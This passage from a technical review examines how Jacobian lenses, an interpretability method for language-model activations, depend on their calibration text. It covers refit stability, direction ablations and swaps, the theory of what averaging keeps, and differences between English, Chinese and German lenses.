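The original lens had a correlation of 0.913. Random subspaces would overlap by about 0.167. Cutting the sample from 100 images to ten therefore changed the directions noticeably without affecting the benchmark. Replacing the final output with the output of the next block, which changes the quantity being estimated, had a much larger effect on both measures. The half-sample figures somewhat overstate the agreement, because each half is part of the full set. Refits with new crops of the images gave a similar overlap of 0.962, and each lens missed at most 0.35 per cent of the sensitivity that the other captured.

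Saini and colleagues also fitted lenses on single images. These lenses had a median overlap of 0.72 with the 100-image lens. Two fits on the same image overlapped even less, with a median of 0.69, so most of the apparent difference between images was noise rather than a sign that each image needs its own lens. Pooling the estimates from the 100 single images brought the overlap with the 100-image lens back up to 0.954.

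These numbers don't carry over directly to language models. This lens squares the Jacobian before averaging, so responses of opposite sign can't cancel as they did in the h² example, and it may be more stable than an ordinary lens. Saini and colleagues also estimate each Jacobian with a few random vectors, which adds a second source of error. Using more vectors per image reduces that error but not the error from the choice of images, which only more images can reduce. The standard language-model fit computes every row of the Jacobian for each prompt, so it has only the error from the choice of text. Apart from the single-image lenses, the tests used one collection of photographs, so they provide a good deal of evidence about the effect of the amount of calibration data but very little about the effect of its kind.

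The GPT-2 replication allows a rough comparison between the effects of the amount of calibration text and the choice of positions. Going from 30 to 150 sequences left the results essentially unchanged. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each sequence improved the average rank of the correct token in early layers from 8,320 to 408, even though it reduced the amount of data. The same exclusion made no meaningful difference on Sonnet 4.5. GPT-2 has a few dimensions with extremely large activations, which may distort the average most at the first positions in a sequence. The choice of positions is part of the definition of the calibration text and can matter more than the number of positions.

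### Ablating and swapping lens directions

The measures so far compare lenses with each other or with known answers. Ablations and swaps test whether the model's output depends on a direction that a lens has found. For each token, a Jacobian lens supplies a direction v, which is that token's row of the matrix UJ. Ablating it means removing the part of the activation that lies along v,

h′ = h − (v·h / ‖v‖²) v,

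and letting the model continue from h′. Gurnee and colleagues measured the effect as the KL divergence between the output probabilities before and after. For questions with an unstated intermediate step, ablating the Jacobian lens's direction for that step changed the output about twice as much as ablating the logit or tuned lens's direction.

A swap exchanges two concepts. Put the directions for the original and replacement tokens in the columns of a matrix V, and compute the coordinates c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V. Then

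h′ = h + V(c̃ − c),

where c̃ is c with its two entries exchanged. If "soccer" has coordinate 3 and "rugby" has 0.5, then after the swap "soccer" has 0.5 and "rugby" has 3. Everything in the activation perpendicular to both directions stays the same.

Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. When they swapped the item it would have named for one outside its ten most likely answers, the new item reached the top five on 88 per cent of trials. They then obtained a vector for each concept without using the lens, and split it into a part built from 16 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part held only 6 to 7 per cent of the vector's variance. Rescaled to the same size, the lens part succeeded on 59 per cent of trials and the remainder on 5 per cent. This is strong evidence that lens directions affect what the model reports.

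Removing a Jacobian lens direction should have some effect, because the lens selects directions by their average influence on the output. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) sets out controls for a similar test on attention heads. The experimenter has to check that the intervention removes what it should, use a continuous measure that isn't already at its floor or ceiling, and compare the result with matched controls on data not used to choose the heads. In GPT-2 small, five heads passed a comparison with 1,000 random draws of matched heads, but the evidence that they were specific to the task was not robust. For a lens direction, a suitable control would remove an equally large part of the activation along random directions, since larger changes tend to have larger effects whatever their direction.

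Side effects are another reason for caution. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* reports that erasing the direction for a false answer made the response worse in 3 of 25 cases, and concludes that the lens is more useful for reading activations than for changing them.

A successful swap also gives little evidence about the effect of the calibration text. Suppose lenses fitted on two kinds of text have directions for "rugby" with a cosine similarity of 0.7. Pushing an activation along one direction moves it 70 per cent as far along the other, so both might make the model output "rugby", even if the lenses rank different words first on many activations. To test the effect of the text, one would run the same swaps with both lenses and a refit of each, then check whether success rates differ more between the two kinds of text than between refits on the same kind.

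### Three senses of "a property of the model"

Researchers often want to say that a lens reading reflects the model rather than the lens. This claim can mean at least three things.

The strongest claim is that the reading stays the same whatever text the lens was fitted on. A single kind of text that changes the reading by more than refit noise refutes this claim. No finite set of texts can prove it. Agreement across very different kinds of text makes it more plausible, but refits on the same kind of text don't test it.

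In a weaker sense, a reading is real if it is a fact about the model relative to a stated distribution of text. A car's fuel consumption in city traffic is a real property of the car, even though it differs on a motorway. Similarly, the average Jacobian over English web text is a definite quantity that anyone with the model and the text could estimate. Small refit noise shows that the estimate is reliable. The model used to fit the lens has to be stated too. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* fitted a lens to a base model on 616 sequences and reused it on three later checkpoints without refitting. This keeps the map constant across the comparison, but the map averages the base model's derivatives, not those of the later checkpoints.

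The third sense is that the model uses the direction to produce its output on a given input. This is separate from stability. A lens could rank a word first whichever text it was fitted on, from information in the activation that the later layers ignore on that input. A direction could also have a large effect on the output but show up only with a lens fitted on one kind of text. The post-training study therefore treats its lens readings as descriptions, not as evidence that the model uses the information.

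The measures bear on the three senses as follows:

| Measure | Same under any text | Relative to a stated kind of text | Used by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix distance and subspace overlap | A difference beyond refit noise refutes it for the map, though readings may still agree | Close refits show a reliable map | No evidence |
| Top-token disagreement | A difference beyond refit noise refutes it for the activations tested | Low disagreement between refits shows reliable readings | No evidence |
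| Benchmark score | A change refutes it for the score; a steady score leaves individual readings open | Similar scores across refits show reliable average performance | Weak evidence, since a model can hold a concept without using it |
| Ablation and swap | Similar effects across texts show that each lens finds a working direction, not that they find the same one | Similar effects across refits show a reliable causal result | Direct evidence for the inputs and interventions tested |

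The same distinctions apply to a linear probe, with fresh labelled examples in place of fresh passages. Its AUC can stay steady across refits while the scores of individual transcripts change.

Even a formal definition of the distance between two lenses needs a choice of text. Gurnee and colleagues define a lens's J-space as the set of all vectors that a few of its token directions, typically up to 25, can form when added together with non-negative weights. For an activation x, let d_F(x) be the distance from x to the nearest point in J-space F. The distance between J-spaces F and G is then

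Δ(F, G) = ( E[ (d_F(x) − d_G(x))² ] )^½,

where the average runs over activations from a chosen distribution. Two J-spaces are close if they approximate those activations about equally well, even if they have no directions in common.

This distance suits comparisons of candidate workspaces, but it doesn't compare readings. If two lenses differed only in having the directions for "safe" and "unsafe" swapped, their J-spaces would contain the same points and the distance would be zero, yet they would assign opposite words to the same activation. The distance can also miss differences confined to one subject. If the chosen distribution contains no conversations about oversight, two lenses could diverge on such conversations without increasing the distance.

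## Which directions survive averaging over many contexts

A Jacobian lens averages many matrices, one for each context in its calibration text. The average preserves a direction's effect on the output if that effect is the same in every context, but effects that differ between contexts partly cancel. How much a lens should change with its calibration text therefore depends on how consistent the effects of directions in activation space are across contexts.

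### The case for averaging

Gurnee and colleagues average over many contexts to separate a model's general disposition to say a word from the word's use in one prompt. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic invited, gives a reason to expect such dispositions. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves "basketball", "Chicago" and other facts before the text shows which will be relevant. Many later computations could use "basketball", and many other names lead to it, so it is efficient to store the concept along one consistent direction. In some passages, the later computation outputs the word. Averaging over many passages should then reinforce the shared direction while effects specific to individual passages cancel.

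The review also predicts exceptions, since a concept that only one circuit writes and only one other circuit reads does not need a shared direction. Even for concepts that have one, the review describes the averaged Jacobian as a "crude approach" that will find noisy directions.

Mackey and colleagues tested what averaging contributes by replacing the averaged matrix with the exact Jacobian at each activation. They looked for known intermediate concepts in six sets of prompts:

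| Model | Concept ranked first: averaged / exact | Concept in top ten: averaged / exact | Typical rank: averaged / exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 20% / 30% | 41% / 41% | 462 / 466 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 20% / 29% | 51% / 39% | 251 / 461 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 31% / 24% | 60% / 48% | 24 / 187 |

(The typical rank is the mean of the six sets' median ranks, and lower is better.)

The exact Jacobian ranked the concept first more often than the average did in two of the three models, but averaging did as well or better on the other measures. On prompts that translate between languages, the exact Jacobian did worse, with the concept's median rank at 53 in Qwen, 89 in OLMo and 23 in LLaMA, against 6, 9 and 3 for the average. On intermediate results in arithmetic, it did better, with median ranks of 1, 1 and 3 against 35, 7 and 7. Mackey and colleagues suspect that prompt-specific information adds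 noise to the exact version. That information may be useful in arithmetic, since what a model does with a seven depends on whether the prompt goes on to double it or subtract it.

### What averaging discards

The average of several Jacobians can look unlike any of them. Suppose the Jacobian in one context leaves a first input unchanged and multiplies a second by 0.1, and the Jacobian in another context does the reverse. Their average multiplies both inputs by 0.55, so the tenfold difference between the inputs in each context disappears.

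Ostrow and colleagues generalize this example. They construct matrices that all have the same steeply falling singular values, the factors by which a matrix stretches its principal input directions. They assign these values to directions at random. As the number of matrices grows, the singular values of their average all converge to a single number.

They also compared individual Jacobians with their mean in four models: Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-14B. For each model they computed 768 Jacobians on text from 16 datasets, including Wikipedia in six languages, program code, poems and contracts. In plots of the singular values and singular vectors, the mean looked different from the individual matrices. The plots are a poor guide to the size of the difference, because they reduce each matrix to a point in two dimensions and cover only effects one token ahead.

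For a small push v to an activation, Jv is exactly the average response over the calibration text. That average may not resemble the response in any particular context, including the one someone is reading with the lens.

Mackey and colleagues measured cancellation directly for the part of each Jacobian that acts along the surface of real activations. At layer 12 of Qwen-2.5 7B, this part was 40 per cent of the size of the full Jacobian in individual contexts and 38 per cent after averaging, so averaging cancelled it only slightly more than the rest of the Jacobian. At layer 24, it fell from 46 per cent to 16 per cent. The drop in later layers was similar in LLaMA and smaller in OLMo. A plausible cause is that the surface curves, so the directions along it change from one activation to the next. In later layers, averaging therefore removes much of the model's response to the kinds of variation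 its inputs produce.

### Shared and context-specific modes

To explain which effects survive, Ostrow and colleagues borrow from Lyapunov theory, which describes how small disturbances grow or shrink in a changing system. The disturbance here is a small push to the vector h at position t, which then spreads through the remaining layers and to later positions. Let c be a context, meaning a passage together with a starting position in it, and let

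K(c, τ) = ∂y(t + τ) / ∂h(t)

be the Jacobian from that position to the final layer τ tokens later.

They begin with a model in which K is a sum of modes. Each mode has an input direction v, an output direction u and a strength, so that a push along v moves the final-layer vector along u. Shared modes are the same in every context, and context-specific modes are not:

K(c, τ) = Σᵢ exp(Tχᵢ + τγᵢ) uᵢvᵢ* + Σⱼ exp(Tχ_cj + τγ_cj) u_cj v_cj*.

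The first sum runs over shared modes and the second over the modes of context c. T is the number of remaining layers, and χ is the mode's growth rate per layer. The real part of the complex number γ gives the response's growth or decay from one token to the next, and the imaginary part gives its oscillation. The asterisk means transpose, or conjugate transpose for complex vectors.

Averaging over the next H positions multiplies the strength of each shared mode by (1/H) Σ exp(τγᵢ). With H = 128, a mode that stays constant keeps its full strength, a mode that fades by 10 per cent per token keeps about 7 per cent, and a mode that only changes sign at every token averages to zero.

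Averaging over contexts leaves the shared modes alone and shrinks the context-specific ones. Let R_c be the context-specific part after averaging over positions, and let M be the strength of the strongest shared mode. Suppose that R_c is typically no stronger than M, and that two random contexts' responses to the same push overlap by at most a fraction η of the typical squared strength of R_c. Then

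‖E[R_c]‖ ≤ √η M.

If η is 0.01, the remainder is at most a tenth as strong as the strongest shared mode, and no singular value of the lens can differ from its shared counterpart by more than this. The directions are less stable, and the bound on how far they can turn depends on the gap in strength between successive shared modes. With M = 1 and a remainder of 0.1, a gap of 0.6 between the k-th mode and the next means that the remainder can turn the space of the top k input directions by at most about 12 degrees. If the gap is only 0.2, the bound does not limit the rotation at all.

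Much of this model is illustrative. It assumes exactly shared modes with perpendicular directions, separate growth rates for layers and token positions, and context-specific effects that are no stronger than the shared ones. Ostrow and colleagues accept that exactly shared directions need not exist, and their main result requires none of these assumptions.

### Magnitude, lag coherence and context coherence

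The main result describes any direction v of length 1 by three quantities.

Response magnitude is the average size of the change that a push along v makes to the final-layer vector, over contexts and later positions:

a(v) = E[ ‖K(c, τ)v‖ ].

Lag coherence measures how well the responses at different later positions agree within one context. The topic of a document might affect the output in the same way for a hundred tokens, while the effect of a word's part of speech changes from word to word. Let G_c be the average of K(c, τ) over τ from 1 to H. Lag coherence is the share of the magnitude that remains after this averaging:

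ρ_lag(v) = E[ ‖G_c v‖ ] / a(v).

Context coherence measures how well the responses agree from one context to another. A prompt that declares "today is opposite day" would lower it for any direction whose effect the prompt reverses. It is the share of the remaining response that survives averaging over contexts:

ρ_ctx(v) = ‖Jv‖ / E[ ‖G_c v‖ ], where J = E[G_c] is the lens matrix.

Both coherences lie between 0 and 1. When we multiply the three quantities, the denominators cancel and leave ‖Jv‖. The leading singular value of the lens is the largest ‖Jv‖ that any direction of length 1 can reach, so

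σ₁(J) = max over v of a(v) ρ_lag(v) ρ_ctx(v).

Each later singular value is the maximum of the same product over directions perpendicular to the earlier ones. Suppose a push along some direction produces responses with an average size of 2. Averaging them over positions reduces the size to 1.5, and then averaging over contexts reduces it to 0.6. The direction's magnitude is 2, its lag coherence is 0.75 (1.5/2) and its context coherence is 0.4 (0.6/1.5), so the product is 0.6. A direction with half the magnitude but coherences of 0.9 would rank higher, with a product of 0.81.

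This holds for any collection of Jacobians, whether or not the activations are Gaussian, so it avoids the objection to the argument from Stein's lemma. But it is close to restating the definition of a singular value, and it does not show which concepts are coherent in a real model.

The product does not depend on how much activations vary along a direction. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction the lens selects can account for almost none of the activation variance or almost all of it. This is consistent with Gurnee and colleagues' finding that the part of an activation built from a few lens directions never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance.

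In practice people read words and not singular directions. If w is the row of the unembedding matrix for some token, that token's lens direction is

Σᵢ σᵢ (uᵢ·w) vᵢ,

a mixture of all the singular directions. A word whose row w lines up mainly with the weaker output directions gets most of its lens direction from modes that barely survived the averaging. The lens's leading directions could therefore stay the same across two calibration texts while the direction for that word changed a good deal.

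Saini and colleagues averaged JᵀJ for images. This averaging avoids the cancellation but loses the output directions, so nobody could decode such a lens into words.

### Tests on language models and on a toy task

Ostrow and colleagues fitted a lens for each of four models on 512 WikiText articles and took its 50 leading directions. They then measured the three factors on 80 contexts from news, dialogues, poems, contract clauses and recipes. All three factors fell steadily from the first lens direction to the last, and the lens directions were more coherent than random ones in every model. The directions of greatest activation variance also produced large responses, and on Qwen3-14B they matched the lens directions after the first five, but the alternatives showed far less order overall. The formula guarantees that the product of the factors falls on the text used for fitting, but not that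 each factor falls separately or that the pattern holds on other kinds of text.

They trained small two-layer transformers on a toy task in which they could set context coherence by hand. The models predict sequences governed by three hidden variables, each equal to +1 or −1. Only one token in five displays the variables, so a model must retain what was last displayed to predict well. Each variable also has a key, which appears one token before the display. If the key is +1, the display shows the variable's true value, and if it is −1, the opposite value.

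The share of +1 keys is (1 + ψ)/2, where the experimenters choose ψ. An ideal predictor responds to a displayed value in one way under a +1 key and in exactly the opposite way under a −1 key. On average its response is

(1 + ψ)/2 − (1 − ψ)/2 = ψ

times the full response, so its context coherence is ψ. With ψ set to 1, 0.75 and 0 for the three variables, a lens should rank them in that order.

Lenses on the ideal predictor and on the trained transformers both gave this order. The transformers' results were noisier, with several lens directions tracking the keys or whether the token displayed anything. Their context coherence also covered a narrower range than the theory predicts, because it was well above zero for the variable with ψ = 0 and too low for the other two.

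A second experiment tested whether magnitude and coherence trade off as the product implies. One variable had an effect that rotated from token to token, which lowered its lag coherence, and the other had a steady effect. The experimenters varied how long the steady variable persisted, which changes its magnitude. The theory's prediction of the persistence at which the two variables swapped ranks was exact for the ideal predictor and off by at most about 0.07 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for the transformers.

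### How much a few passages can weigh

Large derivatives affect the average more than small ones. Yan and colleagues call the squared size of the derivative the Jacobian energy, and a small fraction of position pairs holds most of it. In Qwen3-8B, they found that this concentration increased towards the output. Some high-energy pairs linked a position to itself or a near neighbour. The others involved a single position that affected many later ones or was affected by many earlier ones.

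They then built lenses from only the highest-energy pairs, using the same 200 examples each time. They scored each lens by counting the combinations of layer and position at which a known intermediate concept reached the top ten. The score was 18.7 with all pairs, 22.1 with the top 20 per cent, 22.0 with the top 10 per cent and 16.5 with the top 1 per cent. On multi-step factual questions, however, the full lens did slightly better. Still, most pairs make little measurable difference on this benchmark.

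Energy grows with the square of a Jacobian's size, so it overstates how much the largest Jacobians weigh in the average. Suppose 990 of 1,000 passages have Jacobians of size 1 and the other ten have Jacobians of size 30. The ten hold 90 per cent of the energy. If all 1,000 responses to a push point in the same direction, the ten contribute 300 of a total of 1,290, or 23 per cent. But if the 990 smaller responses point in unrelated directions, they add up to only about √990, or 31, while the ten still contribute 300 if theirs align. A few passages can therefore largely determine the lens along directions where the responses from ordinary text don't align.

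It is unclear how often this happens. Yan and colleagues measured concentration across pairs of positions, and every passage has pairs that link a position to itself, so the energy could still be spread evenly over passages. Gurnee and colleagues found that the Jacobians were sometimes heavy-tailed, both within prompts and across them. When they took the median of each matrix entry instead of the mean, which limits the influence of extreme prompts, their benchmark results changed little. This suggests that extreme prompts have little effect on average performance, but they could still have large effects on particular words. A more direct check would be to drop the passages with the largest Jacobians and compare the resulting change with refit noise.

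### What this implies for a change of text

If the theory is right, directions that have the same effect throughout two calibration texts should remain in the lens when one text replaces the other. Directions whose effects vary from passage to passage should nearly vanish from both lenses. Averaging unrelated responses over 100 independent passages still leaves a residue about a tenth the size of a single response, and this residue changes with each refit on new passages. Any word in the readout that depends on such directions would therefore shift between refits, even with the same kind of text.

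This is an inference. Ostrow and colleagues fitted each model's lens on only one dataset and say it is unclear how a different dataset would change the lens.

The inference also needs a qualification, because context coherence is itself an average over a body of text. The toy task illustrates this. The ideal predictor follows the same rule however often each key occurs, so we can keep it fixed and vary only the sequences used to fit the lens:

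| Share of +1 keys in the calibration text | Average response | Context coherence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 0% | −1 | 1 |

The first and last texts both give perfect context coherence, but lenses fitted to them would give opposite readings of the same activation. If a direction has high coherence on one text, its reading should therefore survive a refit on more of that text. We can expect it to survive a change of text only if the average responses on the two texts, J_A v and J_B v, also agree. Averaging also gives little weight to a direction that matters only in rare contexts, even if its effect there is consistent.

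Ostrow and colleagues' measurements are some indirect evidence of agreement across texts. They computed context coherence on a pool of news, dialogues, poems, contracts and recipes, and the directions from WikiText would have been unlikely to score well if their effects had differed greatly among the five. All five kinds of text were in English, but the 768 Jacobians from their other experiment include code and five more languages. Averaging those Jacobians separately for each dataset would test the prediction more directly, although each average would rest on only six prompts.

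## Jacobian lenses fitted on different languages and kinds of text

The most direct way to learn how a lens depends on its calibration text is to change the text and keep the activations the same. He et al. fitted lenses on English, Chinese and German text, applied them to identical activations, and compared the top-ranked tokens. Their results cast doubt on the common inference that a model thinks in English if a lens decodes its middle layers into English words when the prompt is in another language.

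### English, Chinese and German lenses

The experiments used two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral-3-8B. The activations came from the last token of each prompt, at layers 21, 24, 26 and 29 of Qwen and layers 22, 26, 28 and 31 of Ministral. The activation that gave "London" with one lens and 伦敦, the city's Chinese name, with the other came from layer 26 of Qwen. The prompt is in Chinese and includes the fact that Beijing is the capital of China, then stops before naming the capital of the UK.

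The table shows how often two lenses ranked different tokens first, from the earliest layer tested to the latest:

| Lenses compared | Texts per lens | Earliest layer | Second | Third | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English and Chinese Jacobian | 100 | 80% | 66% | 51% | 62% |
| Qwen, English and Chinese Jacobian | 300 | 79% | 61% | 54% | 64% |
| Qwen, English and German Jacobian | 100 | 80% | 78% | 50% | 29% |
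| Qwen, English and German Jacobian | 300 | 87% | 78% | 51% | 27% |
| Qwen, English and Chinese ridge | 100 | 91% | 94% | 78% | 24% |
| Ministral, English and Chinese Jacobian, first pair | 100 | 100% | 85% | 66% | 64% |
| Ministral, English and Chinese Jacobian, second pair | 100 | 100% | 85% | 70% | 65% |
| Ministral, two English Jacobian | 100 | 8% | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| Ministral, two Chinese Jacobian | 100 | 10% | 6% | 2% | 5% |

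The evidence is strongest for Ministral, the only model with same-language refits. The gap was widest at layer 22, where the English and Chinese lenses disagreed on every prompt. On Qwen, tripling the amount of text changed the German figures by at most 7 percentage points, so they were nearly as steady as the Chinese ones.

The German comparison used 90 prompts and left out cognates, words that look alike in the two languages. English and German share an alphabet, so the difference between Latin letters and Chinese characters can't be the only reason lenses disagree. By layer 29, the English and German lenses disagreed on less than 30 per cent of prompts, while the English and Chinese lenses still disagreed on more than 60 per cent. Near the output, the German lens may match the English one more closely than the Chinese lens does, but the two comparisons used different sets of prompts.

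Ridge lenses also depend on the calibration text, so the dependence isn't limited to averaged derivatives. Ridge lenses fitted on different text differed even more than the Jacobian lenses at the first three layers, but much less at layer 29. One possible reason is that a ridge lens is fitted to match the final-layer vector, which gets easier near the output, so two good fits should be similar there whatever text they come from.

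Two lenses can rank different tokens first even when the tokens are in the same language, so He and colleagues also recorded which script appeared most often across layers for each prompt. On 39 of the 80 Qwen prompts, the most frequent script was Latin with the English lens and Chinese with the Chinese lens. Someone judging the model's internal language by script would have reached opposite conclusions with the two lenses on those prompts. This split was less frequent when each lens was fitted on 300 texts, so small samples may have contributed to it.

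This split did not appear on control prompts whose expected answer was a digit or a proper noun written the same way in both languages. This suggests that the Chinese lens doesn't simply favour Chinese characters regardless of the activation.

The calibration texts came from C4's English, Chinese and German pages, which probably differ in subject matter as well as language, so the comparison confounds the two. Fitting the lenses on translations of the same passages would separate their effects.

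### How one activation can give two words

The London example fits the account of averaging that Ostrow and colleagues give. Suppose the unembedding rows for "London" and 伦敦 share a component p that represents the city. The English row also has a component e, the Chinese row has a component z, and all three have length 1 and are perpendicular:

w(London) = p + e and w(伦敦) = p + z.

Now let q be the direction that represents London in a middle layer. Suppose the later layers put the city into the language of the surrounding text. A push along q then moves the final-layer vector by p + e in English passages and by p + z in Chinese ones, so

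J_E q = p + e and J_C q = p + z,

where J_E and J_C are the English and Chinese lenses. Applied to q, the English lens scores "London" at 2 and 伦敦 at 1. The Chinese lens gives the opposite scores.

As in the toy task with keys, context coherence is perfect within each kind of text, but the reading still differs between kinds. If the calibration text is 90 per cent English and 10 per cent Chinese, the averaged response is p + 0.9e + 0.1z, which gives scores of 1.9 for "London" and 1.1 for 伦敦. A lens fitted on mostly English text therefore ranks the English word higher, even for an activation from a Chinese prompt.

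Real unembedding rows don't split this neatly. But if the example is roughly right, the two lenses should give similar values for the part of the score that comes from the concept, even when they produce different words.

### Features that the two readings share

Sparse Readout Prism, the method that He and colleagues use to split a token's score into feature contributions, can check for such agreement. To find the features, they train a sparse autoencoder on the rows of the unembedding matrix, which approximates each row w as

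w = μ + Σᵢ aᵢdᵢ + r.

Here μ is an average row, the dᵢ are feature directions, the aᵢ are the token's coefficients on them, and r is the remainder. Each token has at most 128 nonzero coefficients in the Qwen dictionary and 256 in the Ministral one. The tokens "London" and 伦敦 could both have large coefficients on a feature for London.

Let x be the vector that a lens passes to the unembedding, after normalisation. The token's score is x·w, so

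score = x·μ + Σᵢ aᵢ(x·dᵢ) + x·r.

Each term in the sum is one feature's contribution. It is large when the token has a large coefficient on the feature and x points along that feature. The terms add up to the exact score because the sum includes the leftover r.

For example, Qwen3.5-2B was given an English sentence about a programmer who reproduced a crash and filed a report of some kind. The logit lens scores "bug" 20.37 above "insect". The features contribute 20.43 to this difference, and the leftover contributes −0.06. The largest contributions come from features for software defects.

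The dictionary depends only on the model, so the same features apply to every lens. This makes it possible to ask whether the feature that contributes most to the English lens's top token also contributes most to the Chinese lens's top token:

| Lenses compared, 100 texts each | Earliest layer | Second | Third | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English and Chinese Jacobian | 26% | 70% | 75% | 70% |
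| Qwen, English and German Jacobian | 36% | 63% | 81% | 80% |
| Qwen, English and Chinese ridge | 11% | 40% | 60% | 72% |
| Ministral, English and Chinese Jacobian, first pair | 44% | 78% | 76% | 66% |
| Ministral, two English Jacobian | 96% | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| Ministral, two Chinese Jacobian | 84% | 95% | 99% | 99% |

In the London example, one feature dominates both readings. But the percentages for shared features also include prompts where the lenses gave the same token, which makes a shared feature much less surprising. At layer 21 of Qwen, the English and Chinese lenses gave the same token for 20 per cent of prompts and the same feature for 26 per cent. So they might have given different tokens but the same feature for as few as 6 per cent of prompts. At layer 26, that minimum is 26 per cent.

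He and colleagues also looked at only the cases where the top tokens differed, pooled across layers. The dominant feature still matched in 44 per cent of these cases on Qwen and in 60 to 61 per cent on Ministral. The London pattern is therefore common, but on Qwen the dominant feature also differed in more than half of these cases.

A single feature is a small part of most scores. In the six models where they counted features, it typically took 65 to 107 to account for 80 per cent of the total absolute contribution, so they also compared the full lists of contributions. The lists from English and Chinese lenses had an average cosine similarity of about 0.70 on both models, which stayed above 0.50 without the dominant features. Different concepts from the same kind of task scored below 0.10, so the overlap doesn't come only from generic features that every token uses. Ministral lenses fitted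 on the same language scored 0.98 to 0.99. The calibration language therefore changes which features contribute and by how much, as well as which word ranks first.

These figures are approximate. The 128-feature dictionary for Qwen3.5-9B captures about 62 per cent of the variance in the token rows, compared with 89 per cent for the Ministral dictionary, so it may miss some differences between English and Chinese tokens. Dictionary training also gives extra weight to tokens that the model predicts on English Wikipedia passages, so the features may describe Chinese tokens less accurately.

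Retraining a dictionary also changes its features. In three training runs on Qwen3.5-2B, the closest matching directions from different runs had a cosine similarity of only 0.31 to 0.34 at the larger dictionary size. A broad feature in one dictionary may be split into several narrow ones in another, which would change how often two lenses share a dominant feature. But on Ministral, the overlap between full lists of contributions was similar with a smaller dictionary.

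Layer depth matters more in practice, because researchers often use lenses to find steps that occur well before a model's output. In every comparison between languages, dominant features matched least often at the earliest layer tested, so switching from words to features helps least at early layers.

### Does the model "think in English"?

When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, in Chinese, for the opposite of 小 ("small"), it answered 大 ("big"). At intermediate layers, the Jacobian lens showed the Chinese answer, the English words "big" and "bigger", and the word "Chinese". When the researchers swapped the directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", the answer changed to 长 ("long"). They suggest that the model "in some sense 'thinks in English'" and keeps track of the language it should translate its output into.

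The English words alone are weak evidence for this. The lens was fitted on text resembling pretraining data, which is probably mostly English, and such a lens can turn a language-neutral concept into an English word. He et al. conclude that the language of the top tokens doesn't establish the language of the computation.

The swap is better evidence, since it shows that the model uses the directions. But it doesn't show that the directions are English. A token's direction in lens J is Jᵀw, so in the London example we can compute how far each direction points along q:

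- The English lens's direction for "London" has a component of (J_E q)·(p + e) = (p + e)·(p + e) = 2.
- The Chinese lens's direction for 伦敦 has a component of (J_C q)·(p + z) = (p + z)·(p + z) = 2.

Both directions move an activation equally far along q, so a swap with either could change the answer. The English and Chinese lenses each label the concept with a word in their own language. Repeating the antonym experiment with a lens fitted on Chinese, swapping 大 for 长, could show whether the label matters.

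Another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues complicates the idea of translation. They gave the model eight passages and swapped the lens direction for each passage's language with that of another language. When they swapped Spanish for French on a Spanish passage, the model said that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo when asked for an author in the passage's language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The lens direction for a language therefore affects answers about the language but doesn't control which language the model writes in, at least when it is continuing a text.

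Some evidence for an English bias comes from methods with no calibration text. On the antonym prompt, the logit lens also showed "big" or "large" before the Chinese answer, and a mostly English calibration text can't have caused that.

*Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) combines the logit lens with activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to see how the output changes. From English to Norwegian Nynorsk, the logit lens's probability for English function words rose from 0.012 at layer 16 to 0.47 at layer 22, then fell to 0.03 by layer 33. From English to Russian, the probability of Cyrillic tokens stayed between 0.05 and 0.10 up to layer 23, then reached 0.38 at layer 24 and 0.97 at layer 33. The patching results mostly agreed on the layers where these changes began. The paper interprets these results as the model defaulting to English and other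 well-represented Latin-script languages before it settles on its target language. Because each language pair includes English, the results are weaker evidence about prompts that contain no English.

The bias also varies between models. In *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), a case study on Japanese, logit lens readings shifted towards English tokens at an earlier layer in Qwen-3 than in Swallow or CAT-Thinking. In the last few layers, the readings shifted towards English in Swallow and away from it in CAT-Thinking. These readings cover only the first token of the written-out reasoning, and the study describes them as suggestive rather than causal.

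Even without a fitted lens, the language of a token can be misleading. When He and colleagues applied the logit lens to Qwen3.5-2B as it read Dickens's "It was the best of times, it was" in English, the top token at layer 18 on the second "it" was 最差, Chinese for "worst". The corresponding token from Ministral was the English word "worst". In both models, the score came from one group of features for superlatives and another for badness, whereas the reasoning above would imply that Qwen was thinking about Dickens in Chinese.

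The unfitted methods provide evidence that the middle layers of some models are biased towards English. An English word in a Jacobian lens's output adds little to this evidence unless a lens fitted on the prompt's own language also outputs one.

This matters for studies that use ready-made lenses. *U-Space* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, uses released lenses for Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, both fitted on English-language WikiText. It describes the averaged Jacobian as "independent of our downstream tasks and benchmarks". That means nobody tuned the lenses to those tasks, but the lenses may still favour English words.

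The problem is more direct when a study compares languages. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) interprets each direction in activation space by listing the tokens whose Jacobian lens directions align with it most and least. Refitting the lens on another language would show which tokens on these lists depend on the calibration text.

### Evidence that readings are stable

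Gurnee and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from restricting their calibration text or leaving out token positions. They tried leaving out the first several tokens of each sequence. They also tried leaving out positions where the next token was not a letter or number, because the model is predicting structure rather than meaning there.

That result is compatible with large changes in the top-ranked word, because the main benchmark combines pass@k scores over a range of k. Suppose one lens ranks "big" first and 大 second, and another reverses them. Both lenses include "big" in their top k tokens for every k above 1. If this happened on every prompt, the lenses' top tokens would differ 100 per cent of the time, but only the pass@1 part of the benchmark would change.

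The benchmark could also underrate a Chinese lens. If the list of correct answers contains only English words, the lens would get no credit for producing the Chinese word for the right concept. Its score could then drop because the vocabulary changed, even if no information was lost.

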